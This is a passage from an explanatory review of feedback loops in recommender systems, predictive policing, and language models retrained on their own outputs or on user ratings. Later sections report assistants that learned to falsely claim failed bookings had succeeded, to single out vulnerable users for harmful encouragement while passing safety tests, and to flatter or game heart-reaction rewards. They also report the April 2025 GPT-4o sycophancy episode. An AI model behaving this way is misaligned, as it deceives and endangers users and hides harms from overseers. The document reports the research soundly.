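Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from the real ratings in MovieLens 1M, a public dataset in which 6,040 people gave about a million ratings to 3,706 films, and compared three algorithms. MostPopular recommends to each user the most popular films they haven't seen. UserKNN finds users with similar ratings and recommends what those users liked. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) learns 50 numbers for each user and each film, and ranks films by how well the two sets match.

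The simulation ran for 20 rounds. In each round, Mansoury and colleagues trained the algorithm on 80% of the ratings and produced a list of recommendations for every user. Each user then accepted some of the films, with a probability that fell exponentially with a film's position on the list. The simulation generated a star rating for each accepted film and added it to the user's profile.

The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's list shrank, most clearly under BPR, which had started with fairly broad coverage. Mansoury and colleagues present these results as curves without percentages, so the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of its rate. The drop in coverage is probably stronger evidence than the rise in popularity. If popularity means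 the number of ratings a film has, some of that rise is automatic, because the simulation adds ratings and never removes any.

They also give a short algebraic argument. Suppose the log holds $|D|$ ratings with average popularity $\bar P$, and users accept $K$ recommended films whose average popularity is higher by $\theta$. The new average is

$$\bar P+\frac{K\theta}{|D|+K}.$$

If every MovieLens user accepted one film, a round would move the log's average by only 0.6% of the gap $\theta$. The argument assumes that $\theta$ is positive in every round, meaning that the algorithm always favours films more popular than those in its log.

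Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues measured how far the mix of genres in each user's profile moved from its starting point, and it moved further for women than for men under every algorithm. Women's profiles came to resemble the initial mix for the whole population, while men's moved slightly away from it, and the difference between the two groups shrank greatly. Mansoury and colleagues explain that the algorithms tended to recommend films that men had rated because men had supplied most of the ratings.

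The response rule made this drift very easy. The chance of accepting a film depended only on its position in the list, so a simulated woman was just as likely to accept the top film whether or not it suited her. Real users who skipped unsuitable films would slow the drift, but we can't tell from the study by how much. Mansoury and colleagues specify that the system's representation of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

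The rule for star ratings is also odd. It multiplies the film's average rating by the standard deviation of the user's ratings, then adds the user's average rating and some noise. For a user who averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a film that averages 3.5, this gives 7 before noise, which the simulation cuts to the maximum of 5. Unless Mansoury and colleagues rescaled the film averages first, nearly every simulated rating was five stars. This would affect only UserKNN, since the other two algorithms ignore rating values.

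The simulation also has no true measure of how much anyone would enjoy a film, so it cannot distinguish popularity bias from deserved success. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in their review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that a loop can be beneficial when it brings a high-quality item to more people.

### Retraining once and retraining at every step

An earlier simulation did include true tastes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave each of 100 artificial users a fixed level of enjoyment for every item. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item they had not chosen before.

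A user in this simulation multiplies a slightly noisy estimate of each item's appeal by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's position in the list, and chooses the item with the highest result. The user therefore chooses the tenth item over the first only if its estimated appeal is more than 6.3 times as high.

Chaney and colleagues compared four realistic recommenders, which ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, or by matrix factorisation, the family of methods that includes BPR. They also tested one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by each user's true tastes. To measure how similar two users' choices had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 choices each and 25 in common score one third. They then subtracted the same pair's score under the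 ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

Recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar at first, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. When retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users more similar than the ideal required, and the excess kept growing with further rounds without a corresponding gain in enjoyment. Ranking by popularity had the strongest effect on randomly paired users, and ranking by attributes had the weakest. Users who got less enjoyment, relative to the ideal, had generally become more similar to their nearest neighbour.

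This is better evidence about retraining than a single rising curve because it includes a comparison without retraining, but the two groups differed in more than retraining. The recommenders that trained once did so after 50 steps in which users saw only new items in random order, whereas the repeatedly trained ones began training after ten such steps. The repeatedly trained recommenders therefore started with much less data that no model had influenced, which could explain some of the excess similarity.

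Chaney and colleagues report that other position rules gave the same results. Their simulated users had fixed tastes and could not leave or decline to choose. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, they found that reweighting the data could both raise enjoyment and reduce similarity.

### Users whose interests change

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), at DeepMind, studied the individual loop, in which recommendations change what a person likes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, they represent a user's interest in an item as a number $\mu$, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. They call the loop degenerate if interests move arbitrarily far from where they began. In the simplest case, each time the user sees the item, interest changes according to

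$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\mu_t+b.$$

If $k$ is positive, interest reinforces itself and grows exponentially, unless it starts exactly at the balance point $-b/k$. If $k$ is between $-2$ and 0, as for someone who gradually tires of a genre, interest settles at $-b/k$ however often the item appears. Both cases use the same recommender and differ only in what they assume about the person.

They also prove a version that allows for chance. Interest eventually moves to one extreme or the other if each change is limited in size, strong interest tends to rise by at least some fixed amount, and strong dislike tends to deepen in the same way. A recommender that keeps showing such items can affect only how fast this happens.

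To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated one user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicked more often on items that interested them more. Each click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and not clicking changed it in the opposite direction. For about half the items, a click reduced interest, which pulls the user back towards indifference, so the runaway interests must have come mainly from the other half.

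Degeneration was fastest under a recommender that always picked the most strongly reinforcing items. An "oracle" given the user's exact current interests was second, followed by two bandit algorithms and then random selection. All except the random recommender soon narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

A small amount of random exploration, added as noise to the oracle's rankings, made interests degenerate faster, because the oracle had been repeating the user's initial favourites and now recommended items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration, but even purely random selection from a fixed catalogue did not stop it.

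A growing catalogue worked better. When the number of new items grew with the square root of time, reaching 600 items after 10,000 steps, interests stopped degenerating under random selection and nearly stopped under a bandit algorithm that tries every unseen item first. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that explores less, needed five new items at every step, or 50,100 items by the end, which is enough to fill every list without repeating an item. Interests still degenerated at that rate under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

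### Users who ignore the recommender

Barlacchi and colleagues criticise these older simulations for differing from many current platforms, for example by relying on star ratings, omitting periodic retraining or testing only a few algorithms. Their own model uses data on purchases and music listening and retrains regularly. Users pick from the recommended list with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose without the recommender from items they already know about or might come across.

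In an earlier version, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchases and found that the loop broadened what individuals bought but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Some algorithms made customers more alike and others preserved their differences, so the uniform result of Chaney and colleagues did not hold in this simulation.

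The 2026 study added listening data from Last.fm and revised the finding about individuals. Within any run at a fixed adoption rate, the variety of what each person bought or heard fell over time, for every algorithm and in both datasets. Variety seemed to increase only when Barlacchi and colleagues compared the final results of runs with higher and lower adoption rates. Following the recommender more often changed the level of variety but did not stop the decline. The effect on total demand still depended on the algorithm and the dataset.

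"Independent" choice has a narrow meaning here. Of the items a user considers without the recommender, 40% are the most popular overall, 40% come from the user's own history and 20% are unfamiliar. The chance of choosing one of them also rises with its popularity. If $s$ is the number of times that everyone together has bought an item, the rule multiplies its chance by

$$(1+s)^{G/\tau},$$

where $G$ measures how unevenly the user spreads purchases over items, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. This is close to the urn in which the chance of a draw depends on past counts raised to a power. If $\tau$ is smaller than $G$, the power exceeds one, which in the urn leads to a single winner. The rule also includes a bonus for rare items and some noise, so the match isn't exact, but simulated users can make one another's favourites more popular without any recommender. Some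 of the lost variety may therefore come from this rule, and a run with an adoption rate of zero is the proper baseline.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

Simulations of inspection need a true offence rate, which police records can't supply. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the source of the Oakland data used to test the urn, Lum and Isaac estimated this rate for drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. They found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

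Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software. For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged places for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This part of the study shows that the algorithm carried over a bias already in the data. It contains no feedback loop, because the algorithm worked from the same historical records whatever it had flagged the day before.

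The simulation created a feedback loop by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those extra crimes to the records for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged places and elsewhere kept widening, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

Critics objected that PredPol's product uses crime reports rather than arrests, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the data included reports without an arrest. About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is less tied to public places than dealing. She added that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, since extra patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative. She is right about the direction of the effect, but its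 size depends on the 20% figure, which was assumed rather than measured, and at 0% there would be no loop.

### Two areas with equal crime

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights varied such assumptions separately in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). The report's simpler simulation has two areas in a fictitious city, and patrols follow a forecast that the software updates about once a week. In one set of runs, both areas had the same amount of crime, nobody reported any of it, and the patrols started out split 20/80 between the areas.

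A model that divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 20/80 because each area's share of new records matched its share of the patrols. The urn with equal rates also keeps the split on average. When the agency used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, the second area had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

The agency's explanation is that machine-learning models can put too much weight on patterns in their training data. If an area has 80% of the records and a model sends it 85% of the patrols, the area will supply 85% of the next records, and the model will exaggerate again. Naive Bayes is prone to this because it treats clues as independent. If two overlapping clues each favour an area by four to one, it multiplies them into odds of 16 to one, or a probability of 94%. But logistic regression, which does not assume independence, also produced a runaway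 feedback loop, so double counting can't be the whole explanation.

The agency then changed the conditions. The table gives some of the results for two areas.

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Equal crime and an even start, with naive Bayes | All patrols went to one area, which was each area five times in ten runs, after anything from 75 to more than 400 weeks |
| Unequal crime and few or no public reports, with proportional allocation | A runaway loop formed even without machine learning |
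| Nearly equal crime, but reporting rates that differed more than twofold | The area with less crime got most of the patrols |
| No public reports, and crime easier to see in one area | All patrols could go to the area with less crime |

A second simulation had 25 areas with equal crime, but five started with more recorded crime. Each day, the five areas with the software's highest forecasts each received five times as many patrols as each of the remaining areas. After a simulated year, the forecasts for the original five had risen and those for the rest had fallen. In another version, the initial records matched the true rates exactly, and the software still came to overestimate crime in the top areas. This is hard to avoid under the allocation rule, because five areas always get the extra patrols, however small their lead.

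How much the starting data mattered also depended on the allocation rule. The agency concluded from the two-area runs that the initial split of patrols mattered least of the factors it varied, but in the 25-area runs with equal crime, the historical records dominated the result. It warned that real police forces have people who can question a forecast, and that neither simulation includes them.

### How researchers test remedies

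Bias that a method removes from a model may return when the model is retrained. Stoecker and colleagues therefore looked for remedies that researchers had tested with model updates, either in a simulation or on live users. They screened 347 papers and found 24 that qualified, 22 of them about recommenders. Of the 24, 14 used simulations, seven used A/B tests and three used both. The 347 included papers on other subjects, so these counts don't show what share of remedies had such tests. An earlier survey of popularity bias, which they cite, gives a better idea. It found that 115 of 127 studies, or about nine in ten, used offline tests without updating the model.

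Offline results can mislead because the loop continues after the correction. Stoecker and colleagues cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues (2022) in which remedies that worked at first failed in the long run. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain that a one-time correction leaves in place the feedback mechanisms that can bring the disparity back. They add that accurate predictions alone would not solve the problem. Users pay most attention to the top of a list, so two items with almost identical scores can receive very different exposure.

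The EU agency found something similar with patrols. Correcting the historical records was not very effective on its own, while regularisation, a mathematical restriction that discourages extreme predictions, had some success. The restriction needs careful tuning, because too much of it makes the forecast treat every area alike, which prevents runaway loops but makes the forecast useless for directing patrols.

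Researchers test remedies under different response rules, so it is hard to say which works best. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of Chaney and colleagues' experiment that others can modify. Four years later, Stoecker and colleagues still found a shortage of widely used simulators. They also found that 13 of the 24 studies and most of the live tests measured only performance, for example by click rates, which can rise whether or not a platform's bias has shrunk.

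## Experiments that retrain language models on their own outputs

Researchers who simulate a recommender have to invent a rule for how people respond to it. With a language model, they can run more of the actual loop by training a successor on text the model wrote and then testing the successor. In most of these experiments, bias in the text persisted or faded when the new model simply imitated the old one's outputs. Bias grew more readily when the training favoured some outputs over others.

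### Sampling an answer or picking the likeliest one

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied an early version of the problem, in which people post model-generated labels online and developers later collect them as training data. Their example is a set of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. The pictures don't show which, and 67% of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse", so by the time the dataset has doubled in size, 83% of its labels are "nurse". A model that samples, choosing "nurse" at random 67% of the time, leaves the share at 67%, but it is right only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always picks "nurse".

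They turned this idea into a bound on how far bias can grow. Suppose that in each round people label $m$ new examples correctly, the model labels $k$, and developers retrain on everything collected so far. Let $b$ be the model's long-run bias, and let $\delta$ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. The human labels add no bias, so the data's bias settles at $b\,k/(m+k)$, and therefore

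$$b\le \frac{k}{m+k}\,b+\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The model's bias can never exceed $5\delta$ if it labels 80% of the new examples, or $2\delta$ if it labels half of them. This bound assumes that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset. Fresh human labels limit the bias much as independent reports do in the urn.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In the first, a classifier labelled small images, half of which were dogs. Over about 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. The increases may have been small because the classifier behaved like a sampler, even though it always picks the most likely label. Earlier research had found that classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to give uncertain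 cases a similar mix of labels to the one in that data.

The second task was to identify the activity in a photograph and the people taking part. For activities that the dataset associates with women, 70% of the people were female, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the predicted share rose to 97% when 80% of the labels were model-made and 95% when half were. Feedback therefore added five to seven points to a bias that was already 20 points in the first model. With $\delta$ at 20 points, the bound allows predictions to reach 100%, so it does not limit the bias here. Over the same rounds, the model also predicted men more often for activities associated with men.

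For the third task, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences from the web. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. Repetitive outputs tended to contain many quotation marks, so they counted the marks. The average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, compared with 0.1 in human text.

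Toxicity did not rise with either sampling or beam search. About 23% of the human continuations were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first models' outputs. The models' rate stayed the same with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The loop amplified the beam-search model's existing bias, which in this case was toward less toxic text.

Taori and Hashimoto stabilised beam search by training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. This cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model repeated more of its training data.

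### Seven traits and repeated imitation

Assistants usually sample their answers, so on this account plain imitation should not amplify their biases much. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on newer models with up to 70 billion parameters. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The researchers trained each model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, a mystical tone that they call bliss, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which here meant giving risky financial advice. The resulting "seed" model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on.

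To measure a trait, each model was asked 12 questions, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 100. In one of the sycophancy questions, a user says they have stopped taking their medication because they feel fine. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold excludes most scoring noise, but it also excludes slow drift, such as a rise of two points in each of six cycles.

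In the first experiments, each model learned to imitate its predecessor's chat answers or free-form documents. Roe and colleagues normally started each cycle from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the text. Of 270 runs with documents, 12 amplified a trait: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two.

Amplification was also rare with chat answers and very sensitive to the amount of data. The luck trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the outcome steadier, and imitation then preserved the bias without amplifying it. When each model learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

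Roe and colleagues also reran chat settings that had shown amplification, changing only the random numbers used in training and sampling. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 did. The lower count offers limited reassurance because many retrained seed models never acquired the trait, which left nothing to amplify. For hopelessness and sycophancy, two extra examples could make the difference between a seed model that barely had the trait and one that had it strongly.

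When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated badly. The luckiest model answered almost entirely in emojis, and the most hopeless ones apologised repeatedly. Roe and colleagues consider this a natural limit on amplification, since nobody would keep using such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception. The amplified sycophantic models also became repetitive, but they stayed fairly fluent on the surface while praising users for maxing out their credit cards or choosing essential oils over surgery.

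The figure of 12 in 270 is not an estimate of how often real systems amplify bias, because the runs covered a grid of settings chosen for the experiment, and many used only a few dozen training examples per cycle. The scoring also used single-turn prompts, so it would miss a trait that appears only in long conversations.

### Always preferring the newest answers

Roe and colleagues then replaced imitation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on people's choices without building a separate reward model. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. DPO adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a fixed reference model. For one pair, it minimises

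$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an answer, $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference.

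In this experiment, the chosen answer always came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original one. No person or reward model compared them. This simulates users who always prefer the newest version, however extreme it has become, although real users might tire of it.

When each cycle continued training from the previous model's weights, the luck and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes almost to the maximum score. In the main experiment, every luck run with 80 or more pairs per cycle amplified the trait. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all, so the effect was strongest for traits of tone. Most of the amplified models still scored well for coherence, although their sentences became much shorter.

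The early models in these runs scored about the same on the trait as the original model. Later cycles amplified a difference that the 12 questions had barely detected at the start.

When Roe and colleagues started each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. The covariance result predicts the same pattern.

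Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they ran document training without going back to the original model, so continuing from the previous weights was not enough by itself to cause it. Imitation gives the new model a target to copy, while their version of DPO pushes it away from the original model's answers every time. They therefore suggest that companies limit how many successive rounds of preference training they apply to the same model. A company that restarts from the original model would lose the improvements from earlier rounds unless it trained on that data again.

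### A gender gap in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that bias grew without any preference training. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on professional biographies. The human-written set had 27,752 biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. In the "seeded" version, the model was given the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" version, it was given three real biographies and wrote a new one.

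To test for bias, the researchers showed the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the right occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation, they compared how often the model was right for men and for women. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps across occupations, in percentage points, an average that gives large gaps extra weight. All the runs began from a model trained once on the human biographies.

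| Round | Seeded, continuing from the previous model | Few-shot, continuing from the previous model | Seeded, restarting | Few-shot, restarting | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | – |

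The last column is a good control because it separates the effect of synthetic text from the effect of more training. After four extra rounds on human text, the gap was slightly smaller than at the start. General ability fell with both kinds of text. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 42% to about 34% after four seeded rounds and to about 35% after four extra rounds on human text. Although these scores were almost the same, the gender gap was 20.4 points after the seeded rounds and 12.6 points after the rounds on human text.

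Some of the gender gaps grew in line with familiar stereotypes. In the seeded runs that continued from the previous model, the model recognised female nurses more often than male nurses, by 9 points at the start and 43 after five rounds. For attorneys, the advantage for men rose from 21 points to 49. Gaps in other occupations changed erratically. Between rounds four and five, the gap for people who worked as models swung from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men. The published figures don't include a range across repeated runs, so small differences between rounds may be noise.

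Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect. The seeded runs give this some support, but in the few-shot runs the final gap was larger with restarting. By then, the few-shot model that continued from its predecessor had fallen to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so its smaller gap may be a result of the model breaking down.

### Why imitation gave different results

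The two imitation studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A six-point rise in the gender gap would not have met Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold, although the two scales measure different things. Most of the rise in the seeded runs with restarting also came in the first round, when the gap went from 13.2 to 17.5 points. It ended at 17.9. By the definitions used here, that is mostly a single increase followed by persistence. The few-shot runs with restarting fit this description less well because their gap rose another 2.5 points after the first round.

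Some of the remaining difference may come from how extensively the researchers trained their models. Proskurina and colleagues updated every parameter on nearly 28,000 texts per round, while Roe and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, usually on far fewer examples. Roe and colleagues also planted most of the traits they studied, whereas links between gender and occupation are common in the text that any language model first trains on.

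The sampling method could also matter. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour likely words, though only slightly at 0.9. If one word has a 67% chance and its only rival 33%, sampling at 0.9 picks the first about 68% of the time. If every new model learned those frequencies exactly, the figure would reach 76% after five rounds. This is only an illustration, and the researchers did not test how temperature affected the gender gap.

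Bias also grew under imitation in an experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues (2025), which Roe and colleagues cite. GPT-2 became more politically biased as it trained on political documents it had written. Roe and colleagues' own results suggest that amplification is unusual, but they cannot rule it out for every bias or training method.

### Two models whose users disagree

The theory of Ferbach and colleagues, in which a model comes to suit the users who pick its outputs, covers only one model at a time. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that also learn from each other. They proved that both models stabilize if enough of their training data is real and certain technical conditions hold. But having people select more of the data does not always make a model suit its users better.

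In one experiment, researchers retrained two image generators in rounds. One generator's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool colours. In each round, half of each model's 8,000 training images were real and half were synthetic images selected to match its users' preference. The researchers then gave the warm-coloured model 2,000 extra selected images per round, which raised the selected share of its data from 50% to 60%.

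The effect depended on where the synthetic images came from. In the four settings where at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic images came from the cool model, the extra images improved the warm model's score with its own users. In one setting with a larger share, they lowered the score. In another, each model depended so heavily on the other that neither produced much that its users liked, and the extra selection made little difference. The cool model's images moved the warm model away from the taste that the selection was meant to serve.

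The experiment with language models was less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, each using only data from the other model. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the other's kind of text. This suggests that the test inputs were too different from the training inputs to reveal any conflict. The evidence that selection can backfire therefore comes from the image generators and a simple mathematical model, not from assistants.

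Roe and colleagues assume a constant preference for the newest outputs, so their preference training pushes the model in one direction. Zhang and colleagues combine two conflicting preferences, and the result depends on the mix of the two. An assistant's developer could face either situation, particularly if it trains on text from another company's assistant.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

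The ratings in these two experiments did not depend on who the user was. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who talked to an assistant and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They trained the assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these ratings, collected ratings on its new answers and repeated the process. Their training method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only ratings of individual answers, not comparisons between pairs.

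Williams and colleagues chose four situations in which they expected trouble: therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky behaviour and political questions. They also wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers. The experiments can therefore show how an assistant adapts to such users, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because a simulated user who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly.

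The assistant had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every situation, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, where the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

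Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only a small share of users rewarded the assistant for endorsing harmful wishes. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the assistant, while the others appeared independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else properly. This result did not depend on the notes describing vulnerable users as gullible.

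The covariance result helps to explain this. It applies to each prompt separately, so training can push the answers to different users in opposite directions. The average over all users would barely change. With 2% of users vulnerable, an assistant that gave harmful advice to all of them and to nobody else would have an overall rate of harmful advice of 2%. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with that share of vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training. Those tests use other prompts, which probably lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

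The researchers also let the assistant write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. The assistant nearly always used this reasoning to justify harmful advice as good for the user, and it almost never reconsidered the advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data improved scores on public tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not consistently. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then discouraged users from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

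## Assistant preference logs in live use

Companies that run assistants can directly observe how real people rate answers, which studies with simulated users cannot show. A few have trained on real reactions and published the results, and researchers have searched preference data for signs that people reward agreement. The best-controlled evidence comes from Meta, which trained its chatbot to attract heart emojis and then tested it on the public.

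### Training an assistant to attract hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used these hearts as a training signal. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether new users came back. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on someone's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy an assistant may well both give more hearts and keep using it.

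The reward model estimated the chance that a reply would receive a heart. It learned from a million replies, 100,000 of which had one. Every other reply counted as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it or just hadn't reacted, much as the insurer's database records unchecked claims as honest. Because users seldom give hearts to refusals, this labeling sometimes led the reward model to give correct refusals low scores. It also left the model poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

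Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version had a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight of the heart reward was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. They compared the three on at least a million prompts each in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a system.

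| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The published 95% confidence intervals correspond to an increase in hearts of roughly 1 to 19% at the lower weight and 19 to 37% at the higher one. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

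Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

The farewells arose because people often leave a heart to close a conversation they enjoyed, and the assistant's last reply in such a conversation tends to be a goodbye. Replies in the log that contained "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, though most of those hearts were probably for the preceding conversation rather than the goodbye. The reward model learned this association, and training then made farewells more common, as the covariance result predicts for any trait that tends to score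 well.

One retrained version replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. At the highest weight, the assistant kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

However, farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If each additional "bye" reply attracted hearts at twice the average rate, an increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from a change in tone. Han and colleagues found the retrained assistants more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

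The experiment covered one retraining round, and the effect of a second is unclear. The next log would contain many unwanted goodbyes. If users ignored them, the association between farewells and hearts would weaken, and retraining might correct the problem. If users responded by ending the conversation with a heart, the problem would get worse.

Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to screen new releases, alongside other checks. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. The score is a less reliable guide to user satisfaction once an assistant has learned to say goodbye to raise it.

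### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

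OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

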